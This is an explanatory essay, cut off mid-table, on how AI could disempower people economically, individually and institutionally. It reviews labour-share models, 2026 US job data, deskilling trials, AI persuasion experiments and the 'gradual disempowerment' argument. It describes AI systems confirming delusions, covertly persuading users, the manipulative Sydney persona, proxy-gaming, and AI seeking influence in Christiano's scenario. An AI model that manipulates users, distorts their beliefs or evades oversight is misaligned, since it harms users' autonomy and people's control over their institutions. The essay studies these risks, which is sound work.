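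Another of their objections concerns the labour share itself. Restrepo's equations leave out changes in what people buy as they get richer. Richer people spend more on healthcare, entertainment and education, and they may want goods they value because other people don't have them. Some demand is also for human involvement, which computing can't supply. People pay to watch sport partly because the athletes are human, for example. If people always spent a tenth of their income on performances, care and company that only humans could provide, the people who provided them would keep a tenth of national income however much computing there was. Human labour could plausibly keep some of its economic importance this way, but that depends on tastes that nobody can predict and that AI companies would have a strong incentive to change.

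Thompson and colleagues add that computing may not stay on its historical path. Annual improvement in ordinary processors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although specialised chips kept improving for longer. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that even if the cost of automation halved every year, employing people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades. Such delays would give societies longer to prepare and could last a person's whole career, but human work could still lose its economic value eventually.

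### If hands are harder to replace than minds

Computers have long been good at some things people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at things a small child does without thinking, such as picking up a toy. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, asks what happens to wages if it persists.

Bara's example has one cognitive task and one physical task, each accounting for half the value of output. Replicating an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ operations for the cognitive task and 10²¹ for the physical one, ten million times as many. The economy has a billion hours of labour a year, about half a million full-time workers, and computing grows by 22% a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, and the labour share falls from 100% to 50%. The share stays at 50% until about year 92, when there is enough computing to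 automate the physical work too, and then falls to zero.

The figures are rough, and the long interval depends on slow growth in computing. If computing doubled every year, the same calculation would give about 3 years for the cognitive task and 27 for the physical one. Bara says the modified model drops an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but Restrepo's α already varies between tasks. The labour share can stay positive for ever if α is infinite for some essential physical work, or if the supply of computing is limited. In Bara's example the share would also be constant, because the two kinds of work are combined with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. With a higher elasticity, the share going to physical work would shrink even if only people could do it.

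In such a world, the accountant in Case A might earn a good living as an electrician. Pay for physical work would rise with output, possibly for decades, but former office workers would have to learn trades, and some would be too old or ill to take them up.

### Wages are only part of income

People also live on what they own and on what the state pays them. If average income per person rose from $100,000 to $1 million while the average wage rose from $55,000 to $60,000, capital would earn the other $940,000 per person. Everyone would be rich if they owned equal shares of that capital. If a few families owned it all, someone with no capital and an average wage would have $60,000, a little more than before, while the average income would be nearly seventeen times that. The accountant, whose wage has fallen to $5,000, would be destitute.

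A 10% tax on capital income, shared equally, would give each person another 94. The accountant would then have 99, nearly twice the old average wage, without working much. Restrepo mentions two such arrangements, a universal income and treating computing as a public resource whose returns go to everybody.

So the model does not determine whether people in Case A live in poverty or comfort. An economy that produces ten times as much can easily afford to keep them comfortable, and their payment covers little more than rent and food because of a political choice. Voters have already reversed one cut and could presumably vote for a larger payment. But people who live on a payment are at risk because they depend on whoever controls it, and a state that no longer needs workers' taxes may have less reason to listen to them.

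### Being needed

Even a generous payment would not replace everything people get from work. Ruan notes that work also structures their time and gives them an identity, company, status, skills and a way to contribute. People can also get many of these outside work. A choir that meets every Tuesday gives its members company and a routine, chess players earn respect from other chess players, and people learn languages without being paid.

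Contribution is harder to replace. Restrepo observes that work has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. If half of today's workers quit, the economy would collapse, but with AGI, Restrepo writes, "we would not be missed." Hobbies and payments can't change whether other people need someone's work. A government could create jobs to make people feel useful, but people would stop feeling useful once they realised that the jobs existed for their benefit. Thompson and colleagues argue that full automation would also take away the creative expression and constant learning that some people seek in their work, unless AI could offer other tasks that satisfied them in the same way.

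There are good reasons to doubt that people need to be economically necessary to live well. Employers could already replace most employees within a few months, yet many of those employees find their work meaningful. The people who would truly miss them are mostly friends and family, and automation doesn't change that. If an accountant visits elderly neighbours, they may value those visits more than any client valued the accountant's work. Many retired people also live well without being economically necessary.

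These replies show that the loss would not fall on everyone, but retirement is an imperfect comparison. A retired nurse can look back on decades of needed work and lives among people who still do it. In Case A, a child might grow up knowing that nobody will ever need their labour. It is uncertain how much that would matter. The leisured classes of the past offer little evidence, because they had power and status to make up for not being needed as workers.

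### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 can show

American statistics give the fullest picture of whether any of this has begun. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which rules out mass joblessness. But the rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in a month and by a million over a year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*). One economist Rainey quotes called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one and few people are left to hire.

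Low unemployment is a weak test of Restrepo's model, in which people whose skills lose value keep working for lower pay. Pay is a better test, but the data are mixed. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less. But hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose by 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

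The change is clearer in office work. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Most of the gap comes from people whom firms never hired, so it doesn't appear in layoff counts. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the institute's chief economist, extended the 2015–2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year for core white-collar industries and found 3 million missing jobs, while allowing that a generous correction might lower the figure to 2 million.

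Output in those core industries has kept growing. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that their employment is 1.9% below its peak, while employment in the rest of the private sector has grown 4.1%. Rising output with fewer workers is consistent with machines taking over tasks. But AI is very unlikely to have started the decline, because employment peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Firms had hired heavily after the pandemic, and interest rates were rising fast. AI may have deepened or prolonged a slump that began for other reasons, but we can't separate these causes by measuring how far employment has fallen below its trend.

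Layoff counts can link job losses directly to AI, but they rely on the reasons employers give. For example, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers attribute to AI. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. These counts also leave out people companies decided not to hire.

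Young graduates would feel a hiring freeze first. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that about 63% of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, management, business and financial occupations, compared with 17% of people of that age without degrees. These figures show where graduates would be vulnerable, but are not by themselves evidence that AI has harmed them. Ruan stresses that a job's "exposure" to AI describes what is technologically possible and does not predict that anyone will lose the job.

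The studies that Ruan reviews have mixed results. One found that AI adoption reduced employment across local labour markets in the United States. Another found that employment in Europe grew in occupations exposed to AI, mainly highly skilled ones, though this was before generative AI. A third found that workers took up chatbots rapidly but that their earnings and hours barely changed in the first years. In experiments with professional writing and customer support, AI helped the least experienced workers most. This might make beginners more attractive to employers, or it might mean that a firm needs fewer of them. The experiments were too short and too narrow to show which effect is larger.

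The labour share is the statistic closest to what the model describes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives a lower figure for pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income. The bureau's measure covers business output and excludes government, non-profit organisations and households. On the broader measure, 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

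Both measures are at record lows. The model would predict this, but so would several older explanations. GDN Online notes that the share has been falling for decades, partly because of weaker unions and globalisation. The recent changes are also small enough for revisions to matter. The bureau first put the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9% and called that a record low, but later described 53.0% as the lowest on record, which implies that it had revised the earlier figure upwards.

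Productivity data give the model less support. If computing were already replacing labour on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than in the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. Together, the figures are consistent with AI having begun to reduce hiring for some office work, but also with AI having had very little effect so far. They are far from what Case A would produce.

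### Would new work go to people?

In the industrial countries, labour has always recovered from new machinery in the long run, but recovery can take longer than a working life. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Someone who started work in 1780 was almost certainly dead by the time workers caught up. Such a harm is mild to moderate on the scale because society eventually outgrows it, but it can still last for the whole adult life of everyone it affects.

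The recovery is also weaker evidence about AI than about earlier machines. A power loom could weave, but it couldn't keep the mill's accounts, repair itself or teach children, so the new tasks went to people. Ruan points out that new work has historically been important but was never guaranteed. A sufficiently general AI system could take on many new tasks as soon as they appeared. If AI companies didn't build such a system, and people did each new task for even ten or twenty years before machines could do it, employment might hold up well, with workers moving to newer tasks as machines took over the old ones.

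Some forecasters expect the old pattern to continue for now. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management. About 11 million workers in declining occupations might have to move to other work, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. The forecast covers only ten years and is little guide to an economy in which machines can do everything, but it fits Bara's suggestion that physical work could hold its value for longer.

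Even if some new work stays with people, it may not pay well. Restrepo attributes low wages in work that machines leave alone to too many people being available to do it. The accountant in Case A has found a new job of this kind, sitting with elderly neighbours, but earns very little because so many other former accountants are free to do the same.

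## How individuals could lose control of their own judgements and choices

The accountant in Case A has lost a career but still decides whom to trust, how to vote and how to spend the day. AI could weaken the ability to make these decisions too, without anyone taking it away by force. Suppose the accountant gets into the habit of asking an AI system how to answer a friend's angry message, then whether to stay friends, and eventually what to think about the next election. Each request saves effort, and the advice may be good. But after a few years it could be hard to tell whether the accountant's life is guided by the accountant's own judgement or the AI's.

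### When delegation is harmless

Three questions help to separate useful delegation from a loss of agency. Can the person still judge the advice well enough to notice a serious mistake? Can they refuse it without severe consequences? Could they manage without the system if it disappeared or its owner changed it?

A driver using satellite navigation usually passes all three tests, because they can see that a road is flooded, turn off the route and ask someone for directions. A person fails all three if they let an AI system decide whether to end their marriage, no longer discuss it with anyone else and panic when the service is down.

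Failing a test matters most when the stakes are high and nobody independent can check the advice. It isn't always a problem. For example, patients can't operate on themselves and most can't judge a surgeon's plan in detail, but they can get a second opinion, and courts and licensing boards give surgeons good reason to be careful.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, work out what they value or act on those values. Sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, have lost little if they have GPS. Deference isn't always a loss either, since children reasonably defer to their parents.

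In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might misinform them about what lives there, or pressure them into ranking economic needs above the forest. It might also draft a public comment that doesn't express their view, which they submit because they are short of time. The three tests can miss this last case, because the person was able to judge the draft and refuse it but didn't. The tests should therefore cover what people actually do as well as what they are able to do.

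### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Sharma and McCain were working at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. With two outside researchers, they looked for such failures in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from about a week in December 2025. AI models did the reading to protect users' privacy. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

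- Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, the AI confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgements to the AI. In a severe case, they do so systematically and trust no other ethical guidance.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. In a severe case, they do this in many parts of life.

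Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. Each of the other two appeared in more than 0.01%. Moderate cases were more frequent, especially on personal topics. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use.

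A rate below one in a thousand can still produce large numbers. Sharma and colleagues take a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day as their example:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

That is nearly 28 million a year. A person who had five conversations a day would have a severe one about every nine months if everyone faced the same risk, which is very unlikely. Disempowerment potential was more common when users showed signs of emotional attachment, dependence or vulnerability, and about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. A fairly small group of people may therefore account for much of the total.

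The researchers use the word "potential" because these figures count cases where harm could occur, whether or not it did. A visit to the doctor has disempowerment potential in the same sense, because the doctor knows more than the patient and controls the prescription, yet most patients benefit. Transcripts also seldom show what users value or what they did next. Someone who asks for a break-up message may have decided to break up months ago.

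Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

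Classification errors could push the estimates the other way. The AI's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but even a tiny error rate matters when severe cases are so rare. If the AI wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 50,000 of the 76,000 would be false alarms.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will complain about them, so emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones.

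Users more often gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Their ratings were also above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. Apparently, people can dislike the results of bad advice without noticing that their beliefs have become less accurate.

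This could be dangerous if companies train AI on what users like. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use to score responses during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. In this small test, selecting the replies it scored highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common, so the training signal didn't push Claude towards disempowering people, but it didn't correct the problem either.

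### Lost skills and weaker effort

People need some knowledge of a subject to judge advice about it, so reliance on AI could gradually make them worse at checking AI. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI and then test everyone without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials with 1,222 American adults. One group practised with a chatbot that would give complete answers on request, and the other without it. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI, and then gave them a quiz.

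| Trial | People analysed | Task | Unaided score after using AI | Score without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first | 305 | Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second | 585 | Fractions | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, third | 168 | Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Programming | 50% | 67% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weaker participants in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. To fix this, the second trial used a pretest without AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

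People in the AI groups also skipped more of the final problems, though the difference in the second trial could easily have been due to chance. In the reading trial, they skipped 8%, compared with 1% in the other group. Adults are unlikely to gain or lose much reading ability over five short exercises, so reduced effort is a more plausible explanation for the reading result than lost skill.

How people used the AI seems to matter a great deal. In the second fractions trial, those who mainly asked for answers later scored 65%, while those who asked for hints scored 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. InfoQ (2026) reports a similar pattern among the developers. Those who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. People chose their own approach in both trials, so the hint-seekers may simply have been more motivated.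 According to Anthropic, the developers' largest gap was in debugging, a skill people need to check AI-written code.

These trials mostly measure how well people learn something new. Better evidence about losing an established skill comes from a study of experienced doctors, summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Before several clinics introduced AI, their doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI, a drop of about a fifth. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If AI caused it, these doctors had become more dependent on the system.

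Other results are more encouraging. The same paper mentions a study that detected no later loss of skill, and a trial in high-school mathematics in which a tutoring system designed to guide pupils largely avoided the harm caused by unrestricted AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter remedy in an experiment with 704 people practising fractions. Some participants saw regular feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The feedback cut the odds of requesting a full answer by about half and raised the odds of a correct answer on the later test by about half. For example, people who would otherwise have got 50% right would get about 60%. Offering points for using less help had no detectable effect.

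Surveys give limited evidence that using AI weakens people's thinking. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a self-reflection tool for AI users, cites a study of 666 people in which heavier AI use was associated with weaker critical thinking. But people who find thinking hard may turn to AI more often, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that such one-off comparisons do not establish a decline in skill. Another survey questioned knowledge workers twice, but *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) says that it asked whether they felt their skills had declined, without testing those skills.

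Research on older technologies gives reasons for both worry and reassurance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research linking habitual GPS use to a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. It also cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But pupils with calculators still had to decide what to calculate, and a chatbot can take over that step too.

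### How easily AI changes minds

People can be persuaded without losing agency. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuaders, who give people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulators, who deceive them. This distinction is only useful if people can tell good reasons from bad ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did,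 and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were free to reject the AI's arguments but had little ability to judge them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

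Most of the effect faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

These participants had agreed to have someone argue with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

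Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one can't be distinguished from zero.

One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who heard the arguments, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. A passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument, and its influence may fade within days. Users were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing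 to keep using it.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could secretly change what millions of people think about a policy just by rewriting a chatbot's instructions. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the outside world, and this result is consistent with that. But the experiment covered only one policy, the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The experiment also did not test a model trained to be more persuasive, which a company could develop.

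The result is also weak evidence about people who ask AI what to think. Velez's chatbot had to wait for an opening, but users in Sharma's most worrying conversations gave the AI one by asking whether they were right, whether a partner was abusive or what to do next. So far, people seem to ask for such judgements much more about their private lives than about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week of September 2026.

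### What experts expect

*Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025) reports the opinions of 301 technology experts on how AI will change people by 2035. For nine of twelve human traits, including sense of agency, confidence in one's own abilities and willingness to think deeply, more of the experts expected harm than benefit. They were more hopeful about curiosity, creativity and decision-making. Half expected the good and bad changes to being human to be roughly equal overall.

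These are opinions from a non-random sample. The researchers invited more than 2,000 people, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The experts also answered in early 2025, before most of the experiments described above. Their answers are still useful because they raise the possibility that people might make better decisions while feeling less in charge of them. Case B is an extreme example of this.

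### From small losses to a dystopia

Most of these harms are mild on their own. An adult who has forgotten how to add fractions can relearn it, and someone who regrets a message can often apologise. Many small losses could produce a dystopia only if they pushed people in the same direction and something stopped people from recovering.

Suppose AI advice changes the votes of 1% of 100 million voters. If people use many systems with different leanings, most of the changes cancel out, but if everyone uses one system with one leaning, a million votes shift in the same direction. Individual dependence on AI could therefore contribute to a loss of collective control, even if no single voter had changed much.

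People who rely on AI could find it increasingly hard to go back to thinking for themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to instant answers find unaided work more tiring, and so ask for help again. This is still a hypothesis, since their trials lasted only about fifteen minutes. Competition could also make it harder to refuse AI. Sharma and colleagues argue that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the joint work reflects human values less faithfully. An employee who insisted on thinking problems through alone might then lose their job to someone who used AI.

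Children are a further concern, because the adults in these trials learned to read and calculate before chatbots existed. A child who could always get answers from AI might have no earlier skill to recover, and parents and teachers who also lacked the skill couldn't teach it. People in such a society might fail all three tests and still be satisfied, much as Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that may have misled them. But schools could prevent much of this by having pupils practise without AI, and the results for hints and feedback suggest that developers could help too.

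Nobody has yet shown that the losses accumulate in this way. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. *Who's in Charge?* covers single conversations, so it can't show whether a person became more dependent over a year. It also lacks a comparison group. Friends, horoscopes and internet forums also give people false beliefs and bad relationship advice, and without knowing how often, we can't say whether Claude's users are worse off than they would be without it.

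A better study would assign several thousand people, including schoolchildren, to different kinds of AI assistance for a year or more. It would test their unaided skills and judgement at the start, at the end and again some months later. One group would need to use little or no AI, but such people are becoming hard to find. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

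## How a population could lose control of its institutions

People can think clearly, inform themselves well and vote at every election, yet have no influence if their institutions can carry on without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary competition would be enough to put a whole population in this position, without a coup, a war or any AI system that turns against people. Companies, governments and audiences would replace people with AI wherever AI did a job better or more cheaply, and institutions that no longer needed people would gradually stop serving them.

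The paper reasons from history and economics and reports no experiments, so its conclusion is only as good as its steps.

### The argument, claim by claim

Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea of alignment to institutions as well as AI systems, so an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They make six claims:

1. Large institutions serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
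2. People keep institutions aligned in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they also do the work and thinking without which the institutions would stop. The influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.
3. If institutions need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
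5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people will become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Eventually they might not even be able to feed and protect themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

People could lose control of their institutions without anyone intending it, even if AI systems do exactly what they are asked. Suppose two insurers use the same AI system to price their policies. One has staff review every price, so its customers wait two days for a quote. The other lets the system decide, gives quotes in a second and charges 10% less. The first insurer loses customers until it drops the reviews or closes.

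The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that owners who let their AI systems act independently will tend to outcompete owners who check each step, a premise the paper leaves implicit. Legal ownership may therefore be a poor guide to who makes the decisions.

It is easy to accept that being needed gives people influence. Ministers listen to train drivers, for example, because a strike stops the trains. It is harder to show that people lose their influence when they are no longer needed, since they can vote without having a job. The sixth claim is the hardest to show, because people who had lost all their influence might still live well, as they do in Case B.

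### Christiano's earlier account

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He saw a danger that AI would make people much better at reaching goals they can easily measure, but not much better at reaching the goals they care about. He considered this more realistic than the stereotype of a malicious AI system that takes its creators by surprise.

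A campaign can use trial and error to learn how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because it can count how often each message works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping that person decide whether the candidate would bring about the society they want, because nobody can check the answer quickly. It is likewise better suited to reducing reported crime than to preventing crime, and to raising someone's wealth on paper than to giving them more control over resources. A police force that used AI to reduce reported crime might end up with a reporting form that few victims finish, which would lower the figure without preventing any crime.

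Institutions already favour what they can measure. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expected AI to strengthen this tendency until measurable targets, rather than human intentions, determined where society went. The essay calls this "going out with a whimper". People would really get richer for a while, and well-informed people would disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong. The essay also describes a more sudden failure, in which training produces AI systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a breakdown.

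Christiano presented both as problems that would arise if developers failed to build AI that tries to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think a population could lose control even if every AI system followed its designers' intentions, because the designers would work for institutions under competitive pressure. Much of the dispute is about this additional claim.

### The economy

Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Workers' share of national income stayed near 60% for over a century on the measure Kulveit and colleagues use, though two other American measures reached record lows in 2026. So people both make and buy most things. A café's customers have money to spend, so the café sells coffee they like. Most of them have that money because they do something useful for somebody else.

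People also steer the economy on purpose. Workers strike, shoppers boycott brands, and engineers refuse to work for companies they consider harmful. But a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with AI the same day, and a company that engineers avoid can use AI instead.

Competition is only one reason employers replace people with AI. They must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, but face few comparable costs for AI. Expectations can also speed up automation. If students think that machines will soon do translation, fewer will train for the job, and publishers will have to automate sooner because they can't find enough translators.

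Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose their real yearly spending doubles from 70 to 140 while the economy grows from 100 to 10,000. Their share of all spending drops from 70% to 1.4%, and most producers now have other customers to please.

In "absolute disempowerment", people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is enormous. They may have to compete with AI companies for land, energy and raw materials. If a data centre can earn more from a megawatt of electricity than a town can afford to pay for it, the data centre will get the electricity. Films, software and medical advice might cost almost nothing while food and heating became unaffordable. Whether a relative loss becomes an absolute one depends largely on whether the state steps in, for example by reserving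 electricity for homes.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Recipes, religions, songs and political ideas spread from person to person, and useful ones often spread because they help the people who adopt them. Harmful ideas spread too, but the damage has been limited because a community whose beliefs ruined it tended to lose out to other communities, and its beliefs disappeared with it.

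AI could remove this limit. If AI systems come to write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread even if it ruined every person who believed it. AI could also produce and test new ideas much faster than people learn to recognise the dangerous ones.

A small early example is Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar persona in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it survived partly because machines reproduce it easily.

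Human culture could flourish and still become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in.

This is the weakest part of the argument, because people would still choose what to watch and read. The researcher Tom Davidson makes this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critique of the paper. He argues that as long as people have most of the money, they will determine what sells, and they will copy those who use AI in ways that help them flourish. In the discussion below the critique, Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it also shapes demand. Another reader doubts that quantity matters so much. Even if groups that favour human control paid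 for only 1% of AI-written content, this reader argues, people who preferred it could choose it as long as it was equally engaging.

### The state

Rulers have always needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, trace much of modern government to this need. States built schools because they wanted skilled workers, and extended political rights partly because they wanted motivated soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments that invested in education helped create the conditions for democracy two generations later.

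Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, unless machines do their job, as in Case C. AI could also replace taxpayers by producing most of the wealth that the state taxes, and it could replace officials by drafting, interpreting and applying the law.

Governments would have good reasons to make these changes. AI systems can work all night and apply rules consistently. If the government controls them successfully, they also don't take bribes or build a following of their own. A country that refused to use them might fall behind its rivals.

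A population could lose control of its institutions while appearing to be governed very well, with less crime, faster services and regular elections. Ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. A citizen who objected to a decision might find that no official understood it. If AI surveillance also allowed the state to stop every protest before it started, people would lose the threat of revolt, which has restrained governments for thousands of years.

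### How a loss in one place spreads

People usually expect the economy, culture and the state to restrain one another, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. These connections can also do harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence lawmakers and popular attitudes to smoking. AI companies have similar reasons to oppose rules that would reduce their profits, and some own large social media sites, which they could use to influence public opinion.

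A remedy can also move a problem from one institution to another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. If AI takes people's jobs, a public payment like the one in Case A gives them an income again, but they then depend on a state that no longer depends on them for taxes. A government that protects citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would reduce that danger but make the government more vulnerable to whoever manipulates voters.

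These connections can also work in people's favour. An elected government can tax AI companies, protect independent media and keep people in important jobs. Democracies start out with such governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, because protecting people's influence means giving up some of the benefits of AI. If only some countries do so, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least say.

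How worrying this is depends on how much output a country would lose by keeping people in charge, and nobody knows whether the loss would be closer to 1% or to half. A country could easily afford to lose 1%, but if the loss were half, few countries would keep people in charge for long while their rivals did not.

### What oil states show

Some governments already earn much of their money without needing many of their people. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025, argues that AI could put every government in this position. A government that taxes its citizens has a financial reason to provide schools, roads and fair courts, because these make citizens more productive and so increase tax revenue. That reason is weaker for a government that lives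 on income from oil or AI.

The name comes from the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in minerals tend to do worse in the long run than countries without them. The economist Paul Krugman calls this idea familiar but controversial, and three countries show why:

| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
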